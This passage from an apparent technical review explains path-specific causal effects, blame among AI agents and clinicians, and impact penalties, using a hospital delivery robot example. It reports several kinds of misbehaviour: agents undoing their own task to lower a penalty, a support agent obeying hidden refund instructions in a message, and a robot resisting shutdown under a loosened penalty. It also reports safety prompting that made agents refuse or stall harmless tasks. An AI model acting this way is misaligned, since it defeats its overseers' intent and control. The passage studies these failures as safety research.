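Because of this change of meaning, an interventional effect can differ from zero even when the mechanism through the mediator operates for nobody, a 2022 result by Miles that Díaz cites. Suppose a hospital has two kinds of ward in equal numbers. On one kind, the robot props the fire door open, but sprinklers make this harmless. On the other kind, an open door would lower the outcome by 6, but the robot never opens it. The robot therefore does no harm through the door on any ward. If the hospital has not recorded each ward's kind, the random draws assign an open door to half of the vulnerable wards, and the interventional effect is −6 × ½ × ½ = −1.5.

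Díaz's own method leaves the cause itself unchanged and replaces the information about it that passes along chosen arrows with a random draw from the cause's distribution. He compares this to audit studies of discrimination, in which researchers send employers résumés with randomly assigned names, changing the employer's information about the applicant's race but not the race itself. Díaz proves that his measures are zero when no mechanism operates along the pathway, which would avoid the false −1.5. A closely related method replaces the recanting witness on one pathway with a random draw from its conditional distribution, called a recanting twin.

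These measures describe how strongly a cause acts along a pathway. Díaz says that they do not identify actions that would lead to different outcomes. A hospital could use them to find out whether the open door does any harm, but they are less useful for choosing between two plans.

### Splitting the action

Robins and Richardson's approach, introduced earlier with the nicotine-free cigarette, keeps the connection to action by asking whether the action has separate components that each act on only one pathway. The effects of these components are called separable effects. If such components exist, a researcher can vary them independently in an ordinary trial. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops this into a theory that doesn't need nested counterfactuals or interventions on the mediator. Future randomised trials can test the theory's claims.

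The effect of the noise is the easy one to learn, because rubber wheels allow driving without the rattle. A trial with them would show how much harm the noise does.

The door is harder to deal with because the robot needs it for the delivery. Separating "open the door" from "make a noise" doesn't help, since the open door would still both allow the delivery and endanger the ward. The hospital has to find a component that delivers the medicine without exposing the ward. Suppose it installs a small hatch beside the fire door for the robot to pass the medicine through. With rubber wheels and the hatch, the patient gets the medicine and becomes drowsy, the door stays shut, and welfare is 10 − 1 = 9. This is the task effect that the hospital could previously calculate only from the equations.

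The trial also demonstrates a better plan. The robot with the hatch achieves 9 and the original achieves 4, so the hospital has no reason to go back to the original after measuring its side effects. More generally, if a designer can split an agent's action into one component that does the task and another that causes the harm, the agent can perform the first alone. The new plan is less harmful whenever dropping the second component improves the outcome, which the trial measures. Quieter wheels, for example, would not help on the draughty ward from the last section, because the draught wakes the patients anyway.

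If nobody can find a split, no available plan reaches 9. The figure is still meaningful under Pearl's definition, but the hospital can't act on it and can only choose between the original plan and doing nothing.

Before a split is trusted, it should pass two checks. Performing both components together should reproduce the results of the original action, and neither component should affect the other's pathway. A hatch that leaks smoke fails the second check. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* also proves that separable effects correspond closely to nested counterfactuals in the usual structural models, except when there is a recanting witness. For a harmful means, the hatch trial may therefore measure a different effect from the one Pearl defined, but the effect it measures is more useful for choosing a plan.

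### Pathway effects in language-model agents

Splitting is easier in software, because an engineer can send different versions of a message to different components. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with chatbots that have long-term memory in *When Errors Become Memories*. A chatbot's wrong answer can affect later conversation by being stored in memory or by leading the user to ask a follow-up question based on the mistake. The researchers wrote a correct and an incorrect version of the same answer. They then gave either version to the memory system and either version to the generator of the next question, testing all four combinations.

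Both arrows start at the answer, so there is no recanting witness and the two pathway effects are measurable. Xiao and colleagues built 144 conversations of 15 turns, inserted an error at the third turn and followed it for the next 12. When both pathways carried the error, it appeared in the next response more often than in conversations without the error, by 58 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 64 for OLMo3-7B. By the twelfth turn, these gaps had fallen to 4 and 7 points. The memory pathway generally had the stronger and longer-lasting effect. The interaction between the pathways was mostly negative or near zero, perhaps because one pathway was often enough to cause the mistake.

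The researchers then checked whether the pathway effects could guide a repair in Qwen2.5-7B. Three turns after the error, they restored the conversation history, the memory or both. Restoring the history removed 27.5% of the error's remaining effect, restoring the memory removed 70.2%, and restoring both removed 98.3%.

The study used small models, and another language model played the user. A real user might notice the mistake and correct it. The study also kept only conversations in which the error had entered the memory (125 for one model and 120 for the other), so the memory pathway's effect at the start is partly a result of this selection. Still, the design measures separate pathways experimentally, without a cross-world assumption.

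*EDGE* (2026), a method for tracing errors in systems of several language-model agents, uses an intervention closer to holding a variable fixed. To test whether one error causes another, it rewrites the step containing the first error and reruns the agents with every tool output fixed at its original value. This measures a controlled direct effect along the agents' chain of reasoning. Fixing the tool outputs isolates that effect, but it also excludes any effect that passes through the outside world, where most side effects happen.

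#### Where the graph comes from

All these methods need a causal graph. A growing number of systems use a language model to draw it, and the graph can vary a lot with the model. In *DCFA* (2026), another method for finding the cause of failures in multi-agent systems, graphs by Qwen3-Coder-30B averaged 68.90 edges on one set of hand-made examples, and graphs by DeepSeek-R1-32B averaged 46.39. The paper treats both as extreme deviations from the average and as signs of poor graphs. A missing edge can hide a recanting witness and an extra edge can create one, so two such graphs could lead to different conclusions about which effects are identifiable.

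In *PillagerBench* (2025), a test in which teams of agents compete in Minecraft, a language model draws the causal graph from a description of the game and updates it after each episode based on what happened. An earlier system confirmed each causal relation by intervening, but this one has to infer these relations from observations, so it may mistake a correlation for a cause.

A causal graph can help an agent even if it is inaccurate. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had agents draw a diagram of their decision, the factors outside their control and their goals, and then reason about it before acting. GPT-4o agents that did this refused risky tasks more often than those given existing safety prompts, by 54, 16 and 13 percentage points on three safety benchmarks. On the benchmark for harmful code, the refusal rate rose from 31%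 to 47%. The share of harmless phone tasks completed fell by up to 14%, mainly because agents asked for permission before reading messages.

The software that checks these diagrams looks for structural faults, such as loops and disconnected parts, but does not check whether an arrow corresponds to a real influence. The experiment therefore supports asking agents to think about consequences, but it does not show whether their diagrams could be used to calculate side effects.

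An agent can also learn the graph by experimenting. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, trained a forward model, which predicts what an action will cause, on artificial systems whose graphs were known. The training data covered 10,000 time steps, and on about half of them the experimenter set a randomly chosen variable to a random value. The model recovered the graph exactly in all 15 runs on systems with 10 variables. With 20 variables, it missed 2 to 4 of the 56 to 66 arrows and added no false ones.

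A planner then used the model's predictions to reject unsafe actions. On a scale where 0 is the error rate of a planner that knows the true system and 1 is that of a planner that ignores its actions, the causal model scored 0.25 on the smaller systems and 0.41 on the larger ones, while the best rivals scored 0.31 and 0.53. The 0.06 difference on the smaller systems was within the noise, but the advantage was clearer for combinations of actions that were absent from the training data.

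The model succeeded only when it was given the right variables. When it had to invent its own, it did worse than the rivals without a causal graph. Madapathi's study contains no language models, and the paper withdraws an earlier claim of a 36-fold safety improvement because the model used to support that claim had learned an empty graph. A hospital could hardly let a robot set random variables to random values thousands of times, as this study did, so the results are closer to an upper limit on real-world performance than to a forecast of it.

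#### Side effects without a graph

Some benchmarks compare the state of the world before and after the agent acts, without using a causal graph. *Agent-Diff* (2026) runs agents on copies of business software and counts any change the task did not call for as an unintended side effect. Nine models scored between 38.0 and 88.1 on its 224 tasks. The office benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* uses lists of authorised changes instead of a graph.

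The paper's results suggest that unauthorised changes are more common when the target is connected to other parts of the environment. Agents made such changes in 22.1% of runs where the target belonged to a larger structure, such as a recurring meeting, and in 21.0% where related records sat in different tools, compared with 9.4% where the target stood alone. The paper presents this as an association because the tasks also differ in other ways.

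Both benchmarks are reliable because they need no counterfactual about the agent's reasoning or the harm that follows a change, but for the same reason they can't separate pathways. *Task Success Is Not Enough* states that it measures breaches of authorisation and not the severity of their consequences. An unauthorised comment on a ticket counts the same whether it alarms a customer or nobody reads it, and an authorised email counts as harmless whatever its effects.

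## Effects that pass through other people's decisions

An unauthorised comment on a ticket does harm only if somebody reads it and reacts. Many consequences of an agent's actions depend on other people's decisions in this way. A causal model can represent each decision with its own variable and equation. But it is hard to label pathways through a decision as intended or as side effects, because the task may require the same reaction that causes the harm.

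Suppose the hospital robot can only leave the medicine at the bedside, and a nurse has to give it to the patient. She leaves her desk when the medicine arrives, so her decision H has the equation H = G. The benefit and the drowsiness now require both the medicine and the nurse. While she is away nobody answers the other patients' calls, which lowers ward welfare by 4:

W = 10GH − R − 3D − 2N − 4H, with R = GH.

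If the robot acts, welfare is 10 − 1 − 3 − 2 − 4 = 0, the same as if it stays idle. The nurse's decision is needed for the +10 but also brings the −1 and the −4, so the hospital can't get the treatment without the unattended desk. The hospital could add separate variables for the dose and the desk and label them differently, but H would then be a recanting witness.

The equation that describes a person's behavior is also less stable than one that describes a door, because the person can learn what the robot does. Once the nurse learns that the robot comes every morning at six, she may finish her calls first.

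### An AI adviser and a clinician

In *Agent-Specific Effects* (2024), Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues studied a similar problem in the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI recommends a treatment, and a clinician who sees both the recommendation and the patient may override the AI. Suppose the AI recommended treatment C, the patient died, and a reviewer wants to know whether the AI should have recommended treatment E.

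The total counterfactual effect is how much this patient's chance of survival would have changed if the AI had recommended E. It could be large even if E is no better than C, because recommending E might have prompted the clinician to step in with a third treatment that works. The reviewer therefore needs to know how much of the effect passes through the clinician.

With one round of treatment, an ordinary path-specific effect is enough. The clinician reacts as if the AI had recommended E, but the patient still receives C unless the clinician overrides the AI. The difficulty starts in the second round, when the AI recommends again and the clinician decides again. The obvious extension keeps the AI's second recommendation unchanged and still prevents the first one from affecting the patient directly.

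A clinician might ignore the AI's recommendations and take over whenever the patient is in critical condition. Treatment E might have kept the patient out of danger, and the clinician would then have acted differently in the second round. But the calculation doesn't let E change the patient's condition, so the clinician makes the same decisions and the effect is always 0.

Letting E change the patient's condition fixes this case but causes another error, because if E is the better treatment, a clinician who never overrides anything can get a positive effect even though he did nothing.

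### Three scenarios instead of two

Triantafyllou and colleagues' solution is the agent-specific effect, which compares three scenarios.

| Scenario | AI's first recommendation | Clinician's decisions | AI's later recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | his natural response | its natural response |
| 2 | C | his natural response | its natural response |
| 3 | C | copied from scenario 1 | copied from scenario 2 |

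The agent-specific effect is the probability of the outcome in scenario 3 minus its probability in scenario 2. In general, let a be the new action, a* the reference action and N the group of agents whose reactions are of interest. Then

ASE<sub>N</sub>(y) = P(Y<sub>a*, I</sub> = y) − P(Y<sub>a*</sub> = y),

where I forces the agents in N to take the later actions they would have taken under a, and everyone else to take the later actions they would have taken under a*.

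This definition handles both difficult clinicians. The one who looks only at the patient would have seen the patient in a different condition in scenario 1, so his copied decisions can change the outcome. The one who never overrides does the same thing in every scenario, so his effect is 0. Pearl's path-specific effects cannot express this quantity because they use only two scenarios, the action and its reference. Triantafyllou and colleagues define a more general kind that uses all three.

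Accountability concerns one recorded case, so the effect also has a counterfactual version. Its reference is the action the AI took, and the background noise must be consistent with the record. If the patient died, the effect on survival is the probability that the patient would have lived in scenario 3.

Data alone do not determine either version. The patient's condition after the first round is a recanting witness, and Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that the average version cannot be identified, even with experimental data, whenever the outcome comes more than one step after the action.

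They get around this by assuming independent noise and noise monotonicity, which means that each variable's values can be ordered so that higher noise never gives the variable a lower value, whatever its direct causes are. For example, if the patient's condition is ordered from worse to better, a patient among the unluckiest tenth of those on treatment C would also have been among the unluckiest tenth on E.

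Researchers can't use records to refute noise monotonicity, because every decision process of this kind has a causal model that satisfies it. They can't use records to confirm it either. They also have to choose the ordering, which is awkward for treatments because antibiotics are neither higher nor lower than a ventilator.

### Tests on a graph and on simulated patients

Triantafyllou and colleagues first tested their estimates in an environment whose causal model they knew. Six agents move through a small graph and try to finish evenly spread over three end points. In 500 failed runs, the researchers found 854 cases where a different action by one agent would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.75. They then computed the agent-specific effects for all 31 possible groups of reacting agents.

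The results stayed fairly close to the truth when the estimated chance of an agent moving at random was wrong by up to 0.05, especially for small effects. Assuming a wrong ordering could make the results much less accurate, although exactly reversing the correct ordering did little damage.

The second environment is a sepsis simulator. A patient has four vital signs and sometimes diabetes. There are eight treatments, which combine antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves earlier. To give the clinician reasons to override the AI, the researchers trained it on a slightly wrong model that overrated antibiotics and underrated vasopressors. They then varied how far the clinician trusted the AI.

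The analysis covers the 9,197 alternative actions, drawn from 100 failed treatments at each level of trust, that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. Even at a fairly high trust level of 0.6, nearly 40% of the AI's actions in this set had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. A reviewer who looked only at the total effect would often have credited the AI's alternative treatment with a rescue that depended on the clinician's response.

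The average effect through the clinician fell as his trust in the AI rose, and reached 0 when he accepted every recommendation. The path-specific measure showed a weaker trend and wrongly stayed positive even then. It was similarly wrong about effects through the AI when trust was zero.

This is good evidence that the agent-specific measure is the more sensible of the two, but the simulator's true causal model was unknown, so the test shows only that the results match intuition. The trends held under five other randomly chosen orderings. But they are averages over many cases, and the ordering may matter more for the single patient a hospital inquiry examines.

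### Separating people from their surroundings

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, went on to divide the whole counterfactual effect of an action into a part through all later decisions and a part through the state of the environment. The part through decisions is the agent-specific effect with every agent in the group, including the one whose action is under review. The part through the state uses Pearl's trick of measuring the reverse change:

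total effect = agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect.

The reverse state-specific effect starts from the world with the new action. It returns the action to its original value but keeps everyone's later decisions as they are in that world.

In one example, a clinician accepted an AI's recommendation of ventilation at step 10, and the treatment failed. Had the clinician overridden the AI and given vasopressors, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. Of this, 0.374 passes through the later decisions of the AI and the clinician, and 0.446 through the patient's condition.

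They divide the 0.374 between the AI and the clinician with Shapley values, averaging over the orders in which the agents could start to react. This is the only method that meets four conditions:

- the shares sum to the whole;
- an agent that adds nothing gets nothing;
- agents that add the same amount get equal shares;
- an agent's share depends only on what it adds, and never falls when that amount rises.

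In a test on 8,728 actions from 600 failed treatments, the separate effects through the AI and the clinician differed from their joint effect by up to 95%. The clinician's Shapley share again fell to zero as trust rose.

The method divides the part of the effect that passes through the patient's condition among the later steps. A step gets a larger share if knowing its chance events would remove more of the uncertainty about the effect. In the example, almost all of this part went to step 13. The step with the largest share is where chance mattered most, which is not necessarily where the most harm occurred. If the model is fully deterministic, the method leaves this part undivided.

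The two parts can be misleading, as in the nurse example. The agent-specific effect of the robot's plan is −4, because the robot stays idle and the nurse leaves her desk for a bedside with no medicine. The reverse state-specific effect is also −4, because welfare falls from 0 to −4 when everything except her decision goes back to normal. The formula gives the correct total, −4 − (−4) = 0. But the nurse's reaction is worth +5 to a hospital that already uses the robot, since welfare would be −5 if the robot ran and she stayed at her desk. That hospital would be wrong to tell her to stay there, even though the two parts seem to show that her reaction only does harm.

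### Giving orders and carrying them out

In another experiment by Triantafyllou and colleagues, a language model instructs two software actors that carry coloured objects across a grid. The researchers forced one actor to pick up a green object when its instruction was to pick up a pink one. The language model then instructed that actor to take the object to the green delivery point, and it did.

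The Shapley method assigned the whole effect through decisions to the disobedient actor, although that actor was following its new instruction. The other actor got none of it because it had not reacted. The language model had reacted but also got none, because it could not move anything itself and the method credits whoever acts on the environment directly.

The researchers then left the actor free and changed the language model's instruction from pink to green. The total effect was the same as before, but now all of it passed through the obedient actor's decisions and none through the environment. An agent that only gives instructions or sends messages therefore affects the world only through others' decisions. A designer who ignored those effects would never find a side effect of such an agent.

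*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with hidden instructions to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, and issues the refund. The last step is the wrong one to blame because, as the paper argues, it only carries out the earlier decision. The paper's method finds the responsible step by changing one step at a time and rerunning the agent.

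Other recent methods for groups of AI agents also measure a total effect, with the other agents free to react. *MACIE* (2025) replaces one agent's actions with baseline actions and uses a learned causal model to predict how the other agents and the environment would respond. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures, removes an agent from a recorded run and replays the run while the others are free to compensate. If several agents would each have caused the harm alone, removing them one at a time doesn't prevent it, so none of them appears responsible. *HANSARD* also removes all the agents at once and compares the result with the single removals to identify harm caused by the group.

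The opposite can happen too. In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024), each robot is harmless alone, but several moving large shelves through a narrow corridor together block it. If it takes two robots to block the corridor, removing them one at a time counts the obstruction twice, just as it did with the harm from the noise and the open door, because removing either robot clears the corridor.

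All of these methods need a causal model of what would have happened. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest replacing their single estimates with bounds. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) takes a related approach to a failed sepsis treatment, changing a limited number of the recorded treatments and testing the result against an adversarially chosen causal model from a set of candidates. More of the simulated patients return to normal vital signs as more changes are permitted. This gives a more cautious answer about the total effect, but it doesn't separate the clinician's part from the AI's.

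### Whose side effect is it?

Suppose the hospital wants to count the unattended desk as a side effect of the robot's actions. The nurse, not the robot, left it unattended, and she could have asked a colleague to cover for her.

On one view, the harm is still the robot's side effect, because it would not have happened without the robot. Excluding it would also create a loophole, since an agent that aimed to break something could persuade a person to do it, and the damage would not count against the agent.

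The other position is that an agent should answer only for what it does itself. On this view, people make their own choices, and an agent that respects them has to leave them free to make mistakes. Counting the effects of the nurse's decisions against the robot would give it a reason to control her, because it could lower its side-effect total by keeping her at her desk even when she had a good reason to leave.

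Both objections are sound, and the causal graph cannot settle the matter. The equation H = G fits both a nurse who weighs up the situation and decides to go and a nurse who goes because the robot raised a false alarm. Most people would hold the robot responsible in the second case but perhaps not in the first. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment for side effects, acknowledges that a full account of an agent's effects would need a theory of moral responsibility that covers its interactions with other agents.

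A middle way is to count effects that pass through other people's decisions only when the agent could be expected to foresee them. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the clinician in their example might be expected to foresee how his own treatment affects the patient but not how an unfamiliar AI would respond. He would then bear 73.5% of the blame for his action, and the remaining 26.5%, the AI's Shapley share, would not count. But foreseeability depends on what an agent knows or should know, so someone has to assess it separately.

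The answer also depends on why the hospital is asking. If it is choosing between this robot and one that can give the medicine itself, it should count the unattended desk in full, because the other patients lose the same 4 whoever made the choice. If it is assigning blame, it should leave out reactions that nobody could have foreseen. When judging an agent's side effects, the safer default is to count harmful reactions unless the person reacting knew the relevant facts and had the authority to decide. The nurse's reaction would therefore count, because she had no say in whether the robot came, even if she knew that her desk would be empty.

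## Penalising only the effects outside the task pathways

Once the hospital has decided which effects to penalise, it can include them in the robot's reward. AI researchers usually do this with an impact penalty, which reduces an agent's reward for changing the world relative to some baseline. The usual penalties do not use pathway labels, and some reward an agent for undoing its own task.

### How a penalty can reward undoing the task

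Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write most such penalties in one form:

reward = task reward − λ × d(s, b).

Here s is the actual state, b is the baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and λ sets how large the penalty is for a given distance. The hospital could take an idle day as the baseline and let d count how many of the variables D, N, G and R differ from it at the end of the day. The robot's plan changes all four, so d is 4.

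The robot's equations leave out time. Suppose the robot collects its task reward as soon as the medicine reaches the bedside, and can act again before the patient swallows it. If the robot then takes the medicine back, the patient has no medicine and stays awake, as on an idle day. Only the open door and the noise count, so the score falls to 2.

Adjusting λ does not remove this incentive. If the task reward is 6 and λ is 1, the robot gets 6 − 4 = 2 for delivering the medicine and leaving it there, and 6 − 2 = 4 for delivering it and taking it back. If λ is 2, it gets −2 and 2. The robot would then rather stay idle than deliver the medicine and leave it there, but it would still do best by delivering it and taking it back.

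Researchers call this offsetting, and it has happened in experiments. Krakovna and colleagues put a vase on a conveyor belt, where it would break at the end, and rewarded an agent for taking it off. Under several penalties that compared the world with one where the agent did nothing, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back. On a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, these agents scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98.

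GreaterWrong's *low impact*, an essay on agents designed to have small side effects, describes the same fault on a larger scale. An AI told to cure cancer with as little impact as possible might kill enough people to keep the death rate unchanged. An AI told to paint all cars pink might obscure people's vision so that nobody noticed.

A related problem appears when the baseline is the starting state. In *SafeLife 1.0*, some patterns keep changing on their own, and an impact penalty led the agent to destroy newly formed ones because this brought the world closer to its starting state. In the benchmark's navigation task, even mild penalties almost stopped agents from finding the exit, without making them safer.

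### When undoing an effect is right

The hospital wants the robot to undo one of its effects by shutting the fire door after the delivery. This lowers the robot's score from 4 to 3 and makes the ward safer. In their work on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues conclude that whether an agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect is part of the task's objective. Lindner and colleagues say that an agent should be free to reverse a state that was only a means to the task, such as an open door, but not a consequence of completing the task.

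*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) removed the incentive by changing the baseline. At each step, its penalty compares acting with doing nothing from that point on. In a simple count of this kind, the delivery adds 4 to the penalty and taking the medicine back adds another 2, so the robot leaves the medicine where it is. But shutting the door also adds 1, so the penalty also discourages the undoing that the hospital wants.

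Krakovna and colleagues suggest keeping the idle baseline and fixing the task reward. The hospital would reward the robot for the patient having the medicine at the end of the day, not for delivering it. With a reward of 6 and a λ of 1, taking the medicine back would then reduce the penalty by 2 but lose the reward.

Lindner and colleagues have three objections to this repair:

- A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also be large enough to outweigh harmful side effects.
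- Some tasks have no final state to reward, because they earn reward bit by bit.
- If the reward continues after the task is finished, the agent has a reason to avoid being switched off.

They propose using a causal graph instead. The agent would be free to undo its other effects but not to interfere with the causal children of the goal state, which are the variables that the goal directly affects. In the hospital's graph, the children of the delivery G are the drowsiness R and ward welfare W. Exempting all of W from the penalty goes too far, because the noise and the fire risk also affect W. A pathway label can exempt just the part of the change in W that is caused by the delivery.

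### Building the penalty from side pathways

Lindner and colleagues did not test their proposal, and there appears to be no published impact penalty that uses path-specific effects. This section's penalty for the hospital robot is therefore also untested. Farquhar and colleagues do use path-specific effects, but in a training objective, which they contrast with methods that only try to avoid change.

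It takes four steps:

1. Choose the outcome Y and the reference action a*.
2. Label each pathway from the action to Y as a task pathway or a side pathway.
3. Use Pearl's procedure to calculate the change in Y when the action a is felt only along the side pathways.
4. Subtract λ times the size of that change from the task reward.

If the outcome is a count of changed variables, the hospital applies the steps to each variable and adds up the changes. Suppose it accepts everything that follows from the delivery. G and R then add nothing to the score, and D and N add 1 each, so the robot's plan scores 2. If the hospital also accepts the open door as a necessary means, only the noise counts and the score is 1.

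| What the robot does after the delivery | All changes from an idle day | Changes at each step, added up | Side pathways, door counted | Side pathways, door accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Takes the medicine back | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Shuts the fire door | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Does both | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

Taking the medicine back no longer lowers the score, whether the hospital labels the open door a side effect or a necessary means. The penalty gives the robot a reason to shut the door only if the open door counts as a side effect. If the hospital accepts it as a necessary means, the robot is indifferent to leaving the door open all day, although the delivery needs it open for only a minute.

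The labels also make λ easier to set. Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. If the delivery earns a reward of 6 and the hospital uses the ordinary count, delivering the medicine, taking it back and shutting the door is the first plan to become worthwhile, when λ falls below 6. Leaving the medicine and shutting the door is worthwhile only when λ is below 2, and is never the best plan. If the hospital instead penalises only side pathways and counts the door, leaving the medicine and shutting the door becomes worthwhile as soon as λ falls below 6.

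However, the new penalty doesn't discourage taking the medicine back. If the hospital rewards each delivery, the robot could deliver and remove the same dose all day without increasing its penalty, which depends only on whether there was noise. The hospital would also have to fix the task reward.

### Scoring welfare or counting changes

When the outcome is ward welfare rather than a count, the side pathways contribute −5 if we count the door among them and −2 if we accept it. Taking the medicine back changes neither figure. Using welfare also lets us separate the effect of the delivery from the fire risk, which a smoke curtain would reduce to 0.

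A penalty that counts changed variables cannot separate the delivery from the fire risk, because both effects pass through the arrow A → D. If the hospital counts the door, the robot receives a penalty of 1 even when a smoke curtain makes the opening harmless.

Counting also ignores how bad a change is. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It would choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen. If the same AI found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage it from doing so. Pathway labels do not help in either case, since all of these changes lie outside the task.

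The count also depends on how the modeller draws the graph. If the graph splits the noise into a rattle and a hum, the noise counts as 2 effects instead of 1. In a very detailed model, the count may not help choose between plans at all. *low impact* points out that every action eventually disturbs something like the weather, so all plans may reach the maximum penalty. Exempting a few task pathways would not change that. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of particular courses of events, which would remove differences that chance would have produced anyway.

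Welfare avoids these problems because it includes the hospital's values, but researchers introduced impact penalties for cases where nobody can write those values down. A hospital with a complete and correct welfare equation could reward the robot for welfare directly. The labels would still be useful if the hospital did not want benefits to offset side effects one for one. For example, it might count losses along side pathways twice. The robot's score for acting would then be 9 − 2 × 5 = −1, so it would stay idle even though the total effect is 4.

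A penalty on the net effect would also allow a different kind of offsetting. The robot could make up for a loss of 3 from leaving the door open by tidying the ward without being asked, for a gain of 3. To prevent this, the hospital would have to add up the losses along each side pathway and ignore the gains.

### Penalties that measure lost options

Two better-known penalties avoid counting variables. They measure how the agent's action changes what it could do afterwards.

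Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, measures how much less reachable each possible state of the world is than in the baseline, and averages the reductions over all states. Suppose the ward's states differ only in whether the patient has swallowed the dose and whether the door is open. An idle robot can still reach all four states. Once the patient has swallowed the dose, two of them are out of reach, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. The open door adds nothing because the robot can shut it again. In this version, the whole penalty comes from the task and none from the fire risk. A version that also counts how long each state takes to reach would add a small penalty for the open door.

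Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions that have nothing to do with its task. For each one, Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is the reward the agent could still earn after taking action a in state s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ × Σ<sub>i</sub> |Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)| ÷ Σ<sub>i</sub> Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅).

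Turner and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, using randomly generated auxiliary rewards. In one world, five of these rewards were enough to prevent side effects, although the researchers had not specified what counted as a side effect.

Neither measure separates effects that the task requires from other effects, so the task reward has to be large enough to outweigh the penalty for the required ones. In Turner and colleagues' grids, reaching the goal ends the episode, and the agent can earn no auxiliary reward afterwards. The penalty for finishing is therefore λ, which leaves a net reward of 1 − λ, so the agent never finishes if λ is above 1.

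This penalty often does little harm, because every plan that completes the task incurs it. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents that had to collect coins in a room full of boxes. The coins vanish once collected, so the task is irreversible. An agent rewarded for being able to return to the starting state lost that reward whatever it did, and it pushed all the boxes into positions from which it could not recover them. Another agent was rewarded for keeping many possible future tasks achievable. Collecting the coins ruled out the tasks that involved them, but the agent could still preserve those that involved the boxes. With two boxes it caused no side effects, though it averaged 0.53 per episode when a neural network estimated the future rewards.

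A pathway label would remove the penalty on required effects, so a designer could use a larger λ without preventing the task. It would not change the ranking of plans that complete the task in the same way, since they all incur the same penalty for those effects without the label. The label would mainly improve the agent's decision about whether to act at all and remove its incentive to undo the task.

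*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to arbitrary scoring functions and addresses the problem of choosing λ by adjusting it while the system runs, which gives statistical guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Adjusting λ sets how cautious the agent is overall, but it does not exempt the task's required effects from the penalty.

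The labels would also have drawbacks. Much of the appeal of relative reachability and attainable utility preservation is that they need no causal graph and no list of permitted effects. A label can also remove a protection that the unlabelled penalty provides. Turner and colleagues penalise increases in attainable reward as well as decreases, because an agent that avoids being switched off can attain more reward afterwards. If the hospital exempts every means that the delivery requires, and somebody tries to switch the robot off on its way to the patient, staying switched on is exempt too, so the penalty would no longer discourage the robot from resisting.

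*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines an impact incentive as covering an agent's influence on a variable, whether that influence helps the agent or is only a side effect. A penalty must cover both kinds of influence to discourage the robot from resisting shutdown, so the hospital should exempt the delivery's consequences but not the means of achieving it.

### When the harm comes from success

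If the consequences of the delivery are exempt, the robot is not penalised for the drowsiness, and giving a double dose adds no penalty. *low impact* raises this objection to exempting the consequences of a completed task. The AI could paint the cars with self-copying pink nanomachines, and the copying would be exempt as a consequence of the paint job.

The hospital could label the drowsiness as a side pathway. The robot's plan would then score 3 on the count, for the door, the noise and the drowsiness. But taking the medicine back would prevent the drowsiness and lower the score to 2, so the penalty would again reward undoing the task. A non-sedating medicine would lower the score by the same amount, so the penalty would not favour it over taking the medicine back. To rule out taking the medicine back, the hospital's end-of-day reward for the delivery would need to exceed λ.

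*Low impact* also suggests comparing a consequence with what usually follows when someone completes the task. Most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice, and very few lead to copying machines. On the ward, the hospital could penalise the robot for the 5 points by which a double dose falls short of an ordinary delivery. But the essay also points out that an AI shutting down a nuclear plant should try to prevent a radiation leak, not produce a typical one. The hospital should therefore penalise only results that are worse than usual, which requires knowing which results are worse.

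### When a task pathway and a side pathway do harm together

On the ward where noise does harm only through an open door, the welfare version of the penalty is 0 if the hospital accepts the open door but not the noise, so the noisy robot gets no larger penalty than a silent one. The count is 1 because there was noise, but it would also be 1 if the door had been shut and nobody had heard anything.

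Measuring by removal fixes this, because the hospital compares the robot's plan with a world in which the robot has effects only through the task pathways. The penalty for the noise is then 6.

The same change of baseline also discourages the robot from taking the medicine back. Removing medicine has no effect on a ward where nobody delivered any, so it carries no penalty when measured alone. Suppose that the hospital accepts what follows from the delivery but not the open door. In the task-only world, the patient has the medicine and is drowsy, the door is shut and the corridor is quiet. The robot's plan differs from that world in two variables. Taking the medicine back would increase the number to four, and shutting the door would reduce it to one.

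| What the robot does after the delivery | Differences from the idle world | Differences from the task-only world |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 4 | 2 |
| Takes the medicine back | 2 | 4 |
| Shuts the fire door | 3 | 1 |
| Does both | 1 | 3 |

Lindner and colleagues call for a baseline that prevents undesirable offsetting but still allows the desirable kind, and in this example the task-only world does both. This result depends on the labels, however. If the hospital labels opening the door as a necessary means, the door is open in the task-only world, and the robot gets a larger penalty if it shuts the door.

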